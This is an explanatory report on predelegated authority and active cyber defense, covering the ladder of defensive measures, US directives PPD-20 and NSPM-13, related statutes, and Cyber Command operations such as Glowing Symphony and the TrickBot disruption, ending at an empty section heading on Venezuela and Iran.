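# Predelegated Authority and Active Defense in Cyber Operations, and What They Imply for Defensive AI Agents

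## What are predelegated authority and active defense, and why would a defender want them?

Predelegated authority is permission, granted in advance and within stated limits, to take an action that would otherwise need case-by-case approval from above. Military commanders have worked under some form of it for centuries, because ships and armies moved out of reach of the governments that sent them. In computer security, it usually comes up with active defense, measures against an attacker that go beyond protecting one's own systems, such as planting decoys, tracking stolen files, or disrupting the machines an attack comes from. Some of these measures affect other people's computers, often in other countries, so organizations tend to reserve the decision for somebody senior, such as a company's chief lawyer, a judge, a minister or a president, but an attack can be over before anyone reaches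 that person. Since 2018, a classified presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, has allowed such decisions to be delegated to the US Secretary of Defense. The question of whether to delegate them now also arises for defensive AI agents, which detect attacks and respond with little or no human approval of each step.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An attacker may break into a network by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee, but many intruders simply log in. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, which draws on the security company's own monitoring, found that 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, because intruders used valid passwords and approved connections. From the first machine, the attacker spreads to others, looking for accounts with more privileges and for important computers. The compromised machines connect outward to a command server, which sends them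 the attacker's instructions and receives stolen data. The attacker may then steal data, encrypt it for ransom, or erase it so that the computers no longer work.

The command server often belongs to someone who has nothing to do with the attack. Security specialists call such machines third-party systems, and attackers like them because they are cheap and hide where an attack started. Attackers now use them in large, organized networks. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with agencies from nine other countries, describes how these networks usually work. The attacker connects to an entry point, and the traffic passes through several hijacked devices before exiting from one that is usually in the same region as the target. Most of the devices are routers in homes and small offices.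 One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024. Several groups may share a network, and some networks also carry the browsing of ordinary paying customers.

So the address on a defender's screen identifies little more than the last machine in a chain. Attribution, the work of establishing which machine, person, group or state is behind an attack, starts with that address. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter comparing nuclear and cyber command, that most investigations end at a hacked and abandoned computer.

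In a hypothetical case, an attacker is wiping a hospital's computers one after another in the middle of the night. The commands come from a single server in another country, which the attacker hijacked some weeks ago. The server belongs to a clinic that keeps its appointments and patient records on it and has not noticed the hijacking. The hospital's security team can see the server's internet address but does not know that it belongs to a clinic or who the attacker is.

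### The ladder of active defense

The team has several options for dealing with the server. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report by a task force at George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, ranks about a dozen defensive measures by impact and risk. *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (Hoffman and Levite, 2017) presents a similar scale and marks roughly where the effects begin to fall outside the defender's network. This section uses a simplified ladder of six rungs.

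The lowest level is blocking, where the defender refuses traffic or stops a program on its own machines. An intrusion prevention system does this automatically by recognizing hostile traffic and changing the firewall's rules to block it. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security counts firewalls and antivirus software as passive defense, which it places below active defense. But in *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser take their definitions from air defense and call blocking active when it responds to a specific threat.

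The next form of active defense is the decoy. A honeypot is a fake system that attracts intruders so the defender can watch them, and a tarpit slows them down. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives an example from payment fraud. A company notices that criminals are trying to trick its finance chief into transferring money. It invites them to a plausible website that it runs, where they enter their bank account details and the company records everything they send.

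A beacon is a piece of code or a link hidden inside a file. The mild kind raises an alarm when someone tries to remove the file from the network. The stronger kind travels with the stolen file and reports the addresses and configuration of the machines it passes through. It begins acting outside the defender's network once the file leaves, which is easy to overlook because the defender only planted a file inside that network. Raghavan and colleagues, who are practicing lawyers, think the legal risk under US law begins at the same point, when the file keeps reporting after it has been stolen.

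Malicious software often looks up its command server by domain name, so a defender who seizes that name can decide where the infected machines connect. In April 2011 a US court allowed the government to take over the domain names of Coreflood, a network of more than two million hijacked computers, and allowed a nonprofit partner to substitute its own command servers. According to Denning and Strawser, each infected computer that contacted those servers received an instruction to stop, and again after every restart. The government left the malicious software in place, partly because removing it might have damaged the owners' computers. In 2026 Google used court-authorized takedowns against IPIDEA, a large network that routes traffic through home internet connections, and removed dozens of domains.

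On the fifth rung, the defender enters the attacker's machine. The government of Georgia did so after a hacker had infected 300 to 400 computers in its agencies. It deliberately let the hacker infect one more and left an archive there labeled as an agreement between Georgia and NATO. When the hacker downloaded and opened the archive, spyware inside switched on the hacker's webcam and searched the hacker's files. Photographs of the hacker appeared in public in 2012. Georgia's code ran on the hacker's computer without consent, and Denning and Strawser class the operation as a counterstrike, although strictly speaking Georgia never broke in. Other defenders have wanted to enter attackers' machines to retrieve stolen data. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security advises against it because a capable thief will already have made copies.

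On the highest rung, the defender deletes, disables or destroys what is on the machine. In 1999 Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, traced a flood of junk traffic to its source and sent it back. States have gone further, and the article *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks* reports that an Australian-led operation collected intelligence from a Russian criminal network and then disrupted its servers. The two highest rungs are usually called hack back, which means entering or damaging, without the owner's consent, a computer believed to be part of an attack. Officials call an operation a cyber effects operation when it aims to manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy, rather than only collect information.

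In the hospital case, the rungs would affect the clinic's server as follows.

| Rung | Where the action takes place | Effect on the clinic's server |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Hospital's network | None. The hospital drops traffic from the server, and the attacker still controls it. |
| Decoys | Hospital's network | None. The attacker wastes time on fake machines. |
| Beacons in stolen files | Planted in the hospital, active wherever the file goes | If a stolen file passes through the server, the beacon reports the server's address and configuration to the hospital. |
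| Seizing a domain | The company or registry that manages the name | The server keeps running, but machines looking for it by name no longer find it. If the attacker was using the clinic's own domain, the clinic may lose its website and email. If the attacker uses a bare numerical address, nothing changes. |
| Entering the server | Clinic's server | The team can study the attacker's tools. It can also see patient records. |
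| Deleting or destroying | Clinic's server | At best the attacker's program disappears and the rest survives. At worst the clinic loses its appointments and records. |

The last row covers a wide range of operations. Feaver and Geers distinguish a pinpoint strike, which ends only the malicious process, from shutting down the whole computer. Hoffman and Levite would also ask how long the effect lasts and how automated the response is. Two operations in the same row can differ more in their consequences than two in neighboring rows.

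Governments use "active defense" for different parts of this ladder. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the phrase began in the US military as a name for interfering with an enemy's attack and sometimes preempting it, and some people now use it as a euphemism for hacking back. Britain's Active Cyber Defence program consists mainly of filtering and takedown services. Japan's 2025 active cyber defense legislation reaches the top rungs, letting police and the military enter and neutralize attacking servers. Australia calls disrupting adversaries abroad "offensive", as in the title of *Offensive cyber* by ASD, its signals intelligence agency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Why a Common Lexicon for Cyber Operations Matters* says such inconsistent usage leads to debates in which the two sides have different operations in mind. It also avoids the word "cyberspace", arguing that every device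 an operation touches sits in some state's territory and under that state's law. Permission to conduct "active defense" therefore means little unless it specifies the rung and whose machines it covers.

### Three ways to approve an action

Under case-by-case approval, a person with authority looks at the facts before each action. The hospital's team, or a government team helping it, would describe the server, propose a step and wait for an answer.

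Authority can be predelegated for a single operation or through a standing rule. For a single operation, an official approves the aim, such as stopping an attack on a particular hospital, sets limits, and lets the team choose the steps and timing. That permission ends with the operation. Standing authority exists before the attack begins and lasts until it expires or someone withdraws it. A standing rule might allow the team to disable any server that is issuing commands to destroy a hospital's data. The official who delegates a single operation knows of a specific hospital and server, while the author of a standing rule must decide before knowing of either.

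In 1957, President Eisenhower authorized instructions that let the U.S. armed forces use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances when there was no time to get a decision from the president. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held such predelegated authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. It was meant for use if a surprise attack killed the president or cut the lines of communication. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it.

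### For and against deciding in advance

The main argument for predelegation is that intruders can move faster than officials can decide how to respond. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes for the same year. Both companies sell defensive services and count only the intrusions they see, so neither average covers all intrusions, but the two are close. Defenders have somewhat more time than these figures suggest, because the attack continues after breakout. But some intruders don't need to spread. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under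 five minutes. An official woken at night is unlikely to decide that fast, because they will want a lawyer's opinion and will want to know whose server it is.

Feaver and Geers add that senior officials rarely understand the technology well enough to choose between responses in a crisis. They can do better by calmly setting out the outcome they want before a crisis begins.

The strength of this argument depends on the rung of the ladder. Blocking needs no delegation from a president or a minister, because system administrators already have the authority to protect their own networks, and Feaver and Geers suspect that this is enough for many threats. In 2017 they doubted that approval was the bottleneck at the top of the ladder, because a serious counterattack took so much planning and skilled work that there would be time to ask. Raghavan and colleagues now discuss Claude Mythos, an Anthropic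 model that finds software vulnerabilities on its own, and tools of that kind shorten the preparation.

The time argument is strongest, then, where blocking fails and a fast step outside the network would succeed. The hospital can block the clinic's address in seconds, but the attacker may come back through another hijacked device. NCSC warns that fixed lists of bad addresses work less well against networks with hundreds of thousands of addresses. But the attacker can also replace the clinic's server, which weakens the case for disabling it. Leonard Bailey, a former federal prosecutor writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, asks how much private operations would achieve when adversaries use disposable infrastructure. If the wiping program is already running on the hospital's machines and needs no further instructions, cutting off its command server may save nothing.

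The main argument against predelegation is that the person who sets the rule cannot foresee every case it will apply to. An official who permits the disabling of "any server issuing destructive commands" probably has a criminal's rented machine in mind. But Feaver and Geers warn that attacks can come from servers connected to public health. Denning and Strawser warn that computers run life support and power grids, and they hold that an action may not be permissible if defenders cannot reasonably estimate its effects. The official could add an exception for medical systems, but the team would then have to find out whose server it is before acting. Every such safeguard takes up some of the time that predelegation was supposed to save.

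The unpredictability of attacks is a reason to let the people on the spot decide, but it also makes it hard to write the conditions under which they may act. Feaver and Geers expect that cyber rules would have to be looser than the nuclear ones were, and loose rules leave room for misunderstanding between those who grant authority and those who hold it. General Curtis LeMay, who led the US nuclear bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if the Soviets massed their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which went well beyond permission to retaliate if the president was dead.

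Their own proposal would let commanders block an ongoing attack without knowing who is behind it, but would require firm attribution before any significant retaliation. In hot pursuit, a commander could disrupt or destroy an adversary's data or computers only when nothing else would stop a grievous attack on the country. Under these rules, the hospital could block the attack at once, but could disable the clinic's server only if no other measure could stop the wiping. Someone on the night shift would have to make that judgment within minutes.

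## How did the United States move from presidential approval to delegated cyber authority?

Since 2012 the US government has moved decisions about cyber effects operations from the president and cabinet toward the Secretary of Defense. Under President Obama, any operation likely to have serious consequences needed the president's approval, and other departments could refer disputed operations to the cabinet. In 2018 President Trump let the Secretary decide on more of these operations, and Congress passed laws supporting them. Obama's rules became public through a leak, but Trump's are still classified and known to outsiders only from officials' remarks and press reports.

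### Presidential Policy Directive 20

Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. It was top secret, but *The Guardian* published it on June 7, 2013, after receiving a copy from Edward Snowden, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, a page by the privacy organization EPIC.

The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* sorts government activity by purpose and place. Network defense is protective work on a computer with its owner's consent, and cyber collection is secret intelligence gathering. Nearly any other operation meant to affect computers outside the government's own networks is a cyber effects operation. It is defensive if meant to protect US national interests against an imminent threat, an ongoing attack or other malicious cyber activity, and offensive otherwise. Deleting the attacker's program from the clinic's server would be defensive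 if done to stop the wiping of the hospital's computers, and offensive if done to punish the attacker, even though the technical steps might be identical.

Defensive operations were generally a fallback for when network defense and law enforcement were insufficient or too slow, though officials could also use them when a senior review found that an operation's advantages justified its risks. Officials had to choose the least intrusive workable method and make all reasonable efforts to identify the target's owner, its location and anyone else who might be harmed. They also needed consent from any country where they expected effects, except for military action the president had approved, self-defense followed by notification, and cases where the president waived this requirement.

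The president had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which meant loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. The head of the department running the operation judged whether it met that standard. The president also had to approve operations with effects inside the United States, except in emergencies.

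Below the line, departments used their existing authority but had to coordinate with the State Department, the Justice Department, the intelligence agencies and others. A working group run by White House staff took up policy disputes. Disputes it could not settle went to a more senior interagency group, then to the Deputies Committee of the departments' second-ranking officials, and finally to the cabinet-level Principals Committee. These groups weighed the threat against the risk of retaliation and of losing intelligence, and considered whose networks the operation would affect and whether to tell the owners.

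Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, cites an account in which the Obama policy required consensus among departments. The policy's text requires departments only to coordinate and lets them escalate disputes, so a department that objected had no veto but could force a decision at a higher level.

### The emergency clause

PPD-20 also contains an early written predelegation. It authorizes the Secretary of Defense to take an "emergency cyber action" against an imminent threat or ongoing attack when there is no time to get the president's approval. Heads of other departments may do the same if they already have suitable authority. The grant to the Secretary is the only new authority in the directive. The action must be a defensive operation, it must follow procedures approved by the president, and the official must determine that it meets all of these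 conditions:

- It is necessary in national self-defense, to prevent imminent loss of life or significant damage with enduring national impact on essential government functions, critical infrastructure and key resources, or military missions.
- Network defense or law enforcement would be insufficient or unavailable in time, and no previously approved activity would be more appropriate.
- It is unlikely to have significant consequences, as defined above.
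- It is meant to be nonlethal in purpose, action and consequence.
- Its magnitude, scope and duration go no further than the threat requires.
- The official has coordinated it with the other departments, when practicable.
- It is consistent with the Constitution and with other US laws and policies, including the president's orders.

Actions likely to have effects inside the United States also had to follow the procedures and any criteria that the president had approved for domestic operations, and were allowed only if military support to civil authorities could not prevent the harm. Until the president approved further domestic criteria, the official needed prior approval unless there was no time to ask for it. After any emergency action, the official had to report to the president as soon as feasible and notify any departments there had been no time to consult.

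The clause requires a serious threat and permits only a limited response. If patients' lives depended on the hospital's computers, the attack might meet the first condition. But the Secretary would also have to determine that disabling the clinic's server was unlikely to kill anyone or provoke significant retaliation, which is hard to judge without knowing who owns the server and who is using it. The clause also moves the decision down only one level. It does not provide for a commander or duty officer to make these determinations, so someone would still have to reach the Secretary during the attack.

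The arrangements for using the clause were also unfinished in October 2012. The directive required officials to develop plans, communications, exercises and training for emergency actions and to report progress within three months. It also required several departments to report within six months on a wider framework of options, roles and "levels of delegation", so the Obama White House was already considering delegation beyond emergencies.

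### Operation Glowing Symphony

Declassified records of Operation Glowing Symphony, a 2016 attack on the Islamic State's online media, show how approval worked in practice. Cyber Command, the US military's command for cyber operations, called the attack its most complex offensive operation to date. Martelle (2018) reconstructs the planning in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, written for the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that obtains and publishes government records. Orders in May 2016 set up a task force to develop tools for damaging and destroying the Islamic State's networks, computers and phones. The operation itself was not authorized until six months later, on November 8.

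The difficulty was partly that the Islamic State's material was on infrastructure in many countries, including US allies. Like the clinic's server, this infrastructure belonged to third parties. Martelle cites *Washington Post* reporting that its location caused political problems for policymakers.

For each mission, the planners had to prepare an assessment of the intelligence it would gain or lose, a political-military assessment, a legal review and a concept of operations. They also had to check for conflicts with other agencies' operations under a 2007 agreement between the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. Some agencies refused to agree when the review ended. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, released with heavy redactions, describes what happened next. Cyber Command's commander tried to settle the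 objections with the agencies' leaders and took those that remained to the Secretary of Defense. The Deputies and Principals Committees then met several times, the planners adjusted the operation, and it went ahead in the form the committees had settled on.

It is hard to tell how much the disagreements between agencies hindered the operation. In the body of its assessment, Cyber Command wrote that the agencies had resolved them in a way that preserved the operation's timing and tempo. In an appendix, it wrote that the time spent negotiating had prevented it from doing something it had originally planned, but the redactions hide what. CyberScoop's coverage of the records quotes one briefing describing the vetting of targets as "lengthy and difficult" and another describing the procedures for avoiding conflicts as "too immature to execute". The redactions also hide the name of the policy that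 governed the objections, so it is an inference that PPD-20 itself caused the delay.

Cyber Command wanted faster ways to settle objections, but it did not ask for immediate delegation. The same assessment recommended evaluating, codifying and testing the new procedures "before considering further delegation of authority". Cyber Command seems to have been less patient three months later, when it wrote in its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* that its ability to challenge the Islamic State was limited without significant policy changes.

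The command judged that the operation had drained time and resources from the group's media. Martelle also cites an outside study by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University, which found a marked drop in English-language extremist activity on Twitter from November 2016. But that activity had been falling since February, and the operation coincided with an offensive against the group in Mosul, so the drop cannot be credited to Glowing Symphony alone.

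### What Congress enacted

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018, addressed a different obstacle, the legal requirement that the president approve each covert action in a written finding. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, but the covert action statute does not define them, so lawyers could dispute whether a secret military cyber operation qualified. Section 1632 of the act largely settled the matter by amending 10 U.S.C. 394, the statute on military cyber operations, to classify clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. Congress also affirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations short of hostilities and in places where no hostilities are occurring.

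Section 394 applies to operations "when appropriately authorized", so it removes a legal doubt but does not settle who must approve an operation. The president still decides that through directives. However, the section's definition of clandestine operations includes those authorized by the Secretary, which suggests that Congress expected the Secretary to give final approval for some operations.

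Section 1642 of the same act concerns active defense against four named countries. In *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, Ney (2020) cited it as congressional support for operations against those countries' campaigns. In 2022 Congress passed a similar provision that covers any foreign power.

| Provision | Who decides | Trigger | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1632 (10 U.S.C. 394) | The Secretary conducts operations, but approval must come from existing authority or a presidential directive | Defending the United States and its allies, including against a foreign power's malicious cyber activity | The War Powers Resolution, which governs the use of US forces in hostilities, still applies |
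| Section 1642 | The president or the Secretary | An "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, including attempts to influence elections | Proportional action in foreign cyberspace, through Cyber Command |
| 2022 provision | The president | The same kind of campaign by any foreign power against the US government or critical infrastructure | Operations in foreign cyberspace under section 394, through Cyber Command |

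Congress mostly learns of operations afterward. Under 10 U.S.C. 395, in the U.S. Code in some form since 2017, the Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation qualifies if it targets a foreign terrorist organization, or a country or its proxy forces, with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities, and if it carries a medium or high estimate for collateral effects, intelligence gained or lost, the probability of political retaliation, or the probability of detection when the military wants to stay hidden. The Secretary can also treat other operations against such targets as sensitive. Training exercises conducted with the consent of the affected countries are exempt, as are covert actions, which have their own reporting rules.

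Section 395 leaves some operations out. If a criminal gang with no link to a state or terrorist group had attacked the hospital, the section would not require notice of an operation against the clinic's server, however much damage the military expected. 10 U.S.C. 396 would separately require written notice within 48 hours if the military used a cyber capability that it had approved for use as a weapon. Otherwise, Congress would hear of the operation in the quarterly briefing that section 394 requires. For operations that section 395 could cover, whether notice is required depends largely on the Defense Department's own estimates. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the notice rule does not change oversight of some preparatory operations, in which the military prepares inside an adversary's networks before a conventional fight. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but it still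 covers only operations intended to achieve a cyber effect.

### What is known of NSPM-13

Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The most authoritative public description is a single sentence in a March 2020 speech by Ney, then the Defense Department's top lawyer, who said the memorandum allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Ney added that department lawyers check operations against both the president's specific authorizations and NSPM-13. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the memorandum is a framework within which the president approves particular missions rather than a general permission.

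Other officials have given a few more details. In a Joint Staff member's 2018 account, reported by Lin, the president always keeps some decisions, and whoever receives delegated authority can make coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites a Joint Staff official who described the delegation as covering effects operations "for a particular mission". Grant Schneider, a White House cybersecurity official, said in 2019 that the new framework was much quicker and had produced "operational success", according to WorkScoop. All of them worked for the administration that wrote the policy, and none publicly stated the upper limit of the delegated authority.

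In practice, the Secretary no longer seems to need an emergency to act without asking the president. PPD-20 let the Secretary skip a required presidential approval only when lives or essential national functions were at stake and there was no time to ask. Under NSPM-13, the president can delegate authority over a category of operations in advance. It is not public whether the Secretary may approve an operation likely to have what PPD-20 called significant consequences.

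Congress also had to wait for the text, and in 2019 senior members of the House Armed Services Committee from both parties were still asking the White House for a copy. That December, Congress passed a defense authorization act that requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services committees when the president delegates authority over military cyber operations.

### How authority reaches the operators

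The Secretary must pass authority down to the forces that conduct operations. An execute order directs a command to carry out an operation, and rules of engagement set out when and within what limits its forces may act. Each commander then issues more detailed orders, which may narrow but not widen the permission from above.

The records Martelle assembled show how Glowing Symphony was authorized. On November 8, 2016, Strategic Command, then Cyber Command's superior, approved the operation by amending its standing order. The next day, Cyber Command issued its own, more detailed order on tasks, staffing and avoiding conflicts with other units, and a day later the task force produced a briefing on that order. A checklist called for routine updates to Cyber Command every six hours and listed disagreements, changes to the mission and calls to stop as special cases. The first authorization lasted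 30 days, and Cyber Command reported that its forces had struck only approved targets. The operation was still running under an extension in July 2017.

The steps under NSPM-13 are probably similar, except that the Secretary can start the process without first going through the cabinet. Cyber Command also no longer reports to Strategic Command, which removes one layer from the chain of command. Cyber Command's orders and rules of engagement are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much an officer on the night shift may decide. To act on the clinic's server, that officer would need an existing order covering this kind of attacker, machine and effect. Congress has left open whether Cyber Command's commander needs more delegated authority, and the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to assess this in its reviews of its cyber posture.

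### The 2022 dispute

The Biden administration kept the delegation but wanted other departments to have more of a say. Much of the dispute concerned operations that may pass through third countries' networks on the way to an adversary. According to *Washington Post* reporting that Lin quotes, the Pentagon could previously override a State Department objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing. Under the revision, it would have to keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead. The State Department would also gain more influence over whether and how the United States warned a country before entering its networks.

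Supporters of the change worried that an operation might disrupt intelligence gathering in a third country or damage relations with its government. In the hospital example, the clinic's government might be friendly, and a department other than Cyber Command would have to deal with it afterward.

The chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to propose a national cyber strategy, saw the proposals as an attempt to limit the Secretary's freedom to plan and conduct operations. One of them, Representative Mike Gallagher, warned that more oversight and interagency input "in the midst of the execution phase" could undermine national security. Delay in the middle of an operation can do harm, because the target may notice and move. But under the reported terms, the Pentagon could still proceed if it explained the override, which is a much weaker constraint than a veto.

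Lin thought both sides were arguing over the wrong choice. Most cyber operations have effects too small to need presidential approval, but a few could have strategic consequences, so the policy should specify which operations need it. Lin would require explicit presidential approval for anything that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control. Attacks on space systems would not need it unless they affected those nuclear functions. Lin's proposal relies partly on the target, which an operator can check in advance more easily than the likely consequences that PPD-20 used.

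The revision left the delegation in place. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2025 that NSPM-13 still governed military cyber operations and had "reportedly" been refined in 2022. The new wording is not public, so the *Post*'s account remains the best evidence of what changed.

### The reexamination since 2025

*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, December 2025) reported that officials in the second Trump administration planned to reexamine NSPM-13 while carrying out a new national cyber strategy. The article relied on four unnamed people, who warned that some of the plans could change. One person familiar with the administration's thinking described an intent to "take off the kid gloves" in agencies that already have legal authority to hack. This suggests looser rules, but the article did not report any proposed wording.

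The strategy appeared on March 6, 2026. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) describes a seven-page plan that calls for expanding offensive and defensive cyber operations. The administration does not appear to have announced the result of the reexamination, and any change to NSPM-13 may be secret.

Two later memoranda are easy to mistake for revisions of the 2018 NSPM-13. In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-12, which HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* describes as a framework for protecting the government's own sensitive systems. The numbering has evidently restarted since his first term, so a new NSPM-13 may be unrelated to the 2018 one. In August 2026 he ordered a program for vetted private companies to disrupt foreign cybercriminals under government supervision, which the law firm Wiley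 covers in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. That program runs under the Justice and Homeland Security departments, separate from the authority delegated to the military.

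## What has Cyber Command done with its delegated authority, and has it worked?

Cyber Command now carries out thousands of missions a year, but outsiders know the details of only a few. Its best-documented attacks disrupted their targets for days before the targets recovered or switched to other tools. Adversaries might have done more harm if the command had not acted, but the government has published almost nothing that would show whether this is true.

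### Persistent engagement and defend forward

The doctrine behind these missions is a few months older than NSPM-13. In the spring of 2018, U.S. Cyber Command's *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* set out what became known as persistent engagement, or contesting adversaries continuously in cyberspace, below the level of armed conflict. The command had concluded that adversaries were gaining ground through steady thefts and intrusions, none serious enough to start a war. It reasoned that if US forces kept interfering, adversaries would have to spend more on their own defense and would attack less. *Ten Years In*, a 2020 collection edited by Schneider, Goldman and Warner, presents the doctrine as the product of the command's first decade, in which it built a force of 133 teams.

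The Department of Defense (2018) adopted a matching policy in the summary of its *Cyber Strategy*. Under "defend forward", the military would disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source, including activity short of armed conflict, with a focus on China and Russia. The department still relied on deterrence against cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force, and said it could use the full range of military responses if deterrence failed. It also endorsed the norm against damaging civilian infrastructure in peacetime. The Cipher Brief's early commentary, *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*, found this endorsement reassuring but insufficient, given reports that the military had just received new authority and a faster approval process.

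Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett gave the doctrine its fullest defense in their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They were close to the policy: Goldman had led the team that wrote the 2018 vision, and Harknett, who explained it to a wider audience in Lawfare, had been a scholar in residence at the command. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deterrence means threatening a cost so that an adversary decides not to act. It suits nuclear weapons because a single use would be catastrophic and unmistakable, and because states can easily refrain.
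2. In cyberspace, states are in constant contact because they share the same networks. Software is full of flaws, and every update can add more, so there is always something to exploit.
3. A threat needs a line that the adversary must not cross. An adversary can stay below any line that would justify armed retaliation and still steal weapons designs or prepare to sabotage a power grid. Each intrusion is too small to punish heavily, but together they can shift the balance of power.
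4. The victim often discovers the intrusion after the attacker already has what it came for, which is too late for a threat to help.
5. Security therefore goes to the state that keeps the initiative, by finding and closing its own weaknesses before others use them and by disrupting adversaries' tools and infrastructure.

The first four steps explain fairly well why threats have done so little to stop espionage. The fifth needs more support, because the failure of threats does not show that disruption succeeds. A state could also keep the initiative mainly by repairing its own networks, and the theory does not establish how much effort should go into operations in other people's networks. Cyber Command's claim that pressure makes adversaries attack less therefore has to be tested against the results of its operations.

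### The Internet Research Agency, 2018

The first well-known operation under the new doctrine targeted the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media. Cyber Command wanted to stop them from spreading false claims about the 2018 midterm elections during the voting and vote count. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2019 that the command had cut off the company's internet access on election day, November 6, and for a day or so afterward. In the weeks before the election, the command had also messaged individual Russian operatives to let them know it had identified them.

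The technical method is secret. A Russian news site linked to the company later claimed that the attackers damaged disks on an office server and wiped rented servers abroad, but failed to stop the company's work. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts.

US officials told the *Post* the operation had worked, and in the narrow sense it probably did. Thomas Rid, a historian of cyber conflict, called it more of a pinprick, annoying but unlikely to deter anyone for long. People associated with the company were active again before the 2020 election, when Facebook removed a small network of their accounts. It is unknown whether the company had planned anything important for the two days it was offline. Social media companies were also removing its accounts at the time, so a quiet election day would not have proved the operation was responsible.

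The *Post* presented the operation as a first use of the authorities granted in 2018. But President Trump said in 2020 that he had approved it himself, so the operation is poor evidence of what a defense secretary does without asking the president.

### TrickBot, 2020

TrickBot was a network of at least a million hijacked computers that its Russian-speaking operators used to steal bank passwords and deliver ransomware. Officials feared that ransomware could lock voter rolls or election-night reporting systems, so Cyber Command aimed to disrupt the network before the 2020 election.

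On September 22, 2020, infected computers received a settings update that replaced the command server's address with 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. A machine looking for instructions would then connect to itself instead of the server. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the update, which its then unknown sender repeated on October 1. Someone had also filled the operators' database with millions of fake victim records. The *Washington Post* then reported, citing US officials, that Cyber Command was responsible. If so, it had used the criminals' own channel to change a setting on victims' computers in many countries without asking the owners.

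The officials did not expect to dismantle the network for good. TrickBot's operators had a backup way to reach infected machines, and researchers saw the network working again within days. The operators also moved quickly to replace servers during a separate takedown that Microsoft began under a court order on October 12. By October 18, Microsoft had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it had originally identified, but the operators had tried to add 59 new ones. Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one of those.

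The election passed without a serious ransomware attack on voting systems. The operation may have prevented one, or the gang may never have intended one. But on October 28, federal agencies warned that criminals using TrickBot and a newer tool, BazarLoader, posed an imminent ransomware threat to American hospitals. The operators kept TrickBot going until February 2022, when they shut it down themselves.

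Disabling the gang's command server for a few days might be enough to save the data of a hospital under attack, but it did little to weaken the gang. Only repeated pressure could have done more. Persistent engagement calls for such pressure, but that requires finding a new way in each time the operators close the old one.

### Hunting on other countries' networks

In a hunt-forward mission, Cyber Command sends a team to another country, at its government's invitation, to look for intruders on its networks. The team helps the host remove what it finds and learns the intruders' methods, so that US defenders can prepare before the same group tries them in the United States. General Joshua Rudd, who took over the command in 2026, reports in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that its teams have deployed more than a hundred times in recent years, to over 30 countries, and carried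 out more than two dozen missions in 2025. The teams often publish samples of the malicious software they find so that security companies can block it.

These missions are probably the easiest part of the doctrine to defend. The host country consents, nobody has to break into an attacker's machine, and publishing an attacker's tool forces the attacker to replace it. One team worked in Ukraine in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, told the House that improved Ukrainian defenses, backed by American and private support, had helped blunt some of the most destructive attacks since then (*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, 2026). The hunt team's contribution can't be separated from that of Ukrainian engineers and companies such as Microsoft.

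However, outsiders can learn little about predelegation from these missions, because a team working on a network with its owner's permission does not need the kind of authority the departments argued over. Such a team is closer to the hospital's own security staff than to someone disabling the clinic's server.

### Venezuela and Iran, 2026

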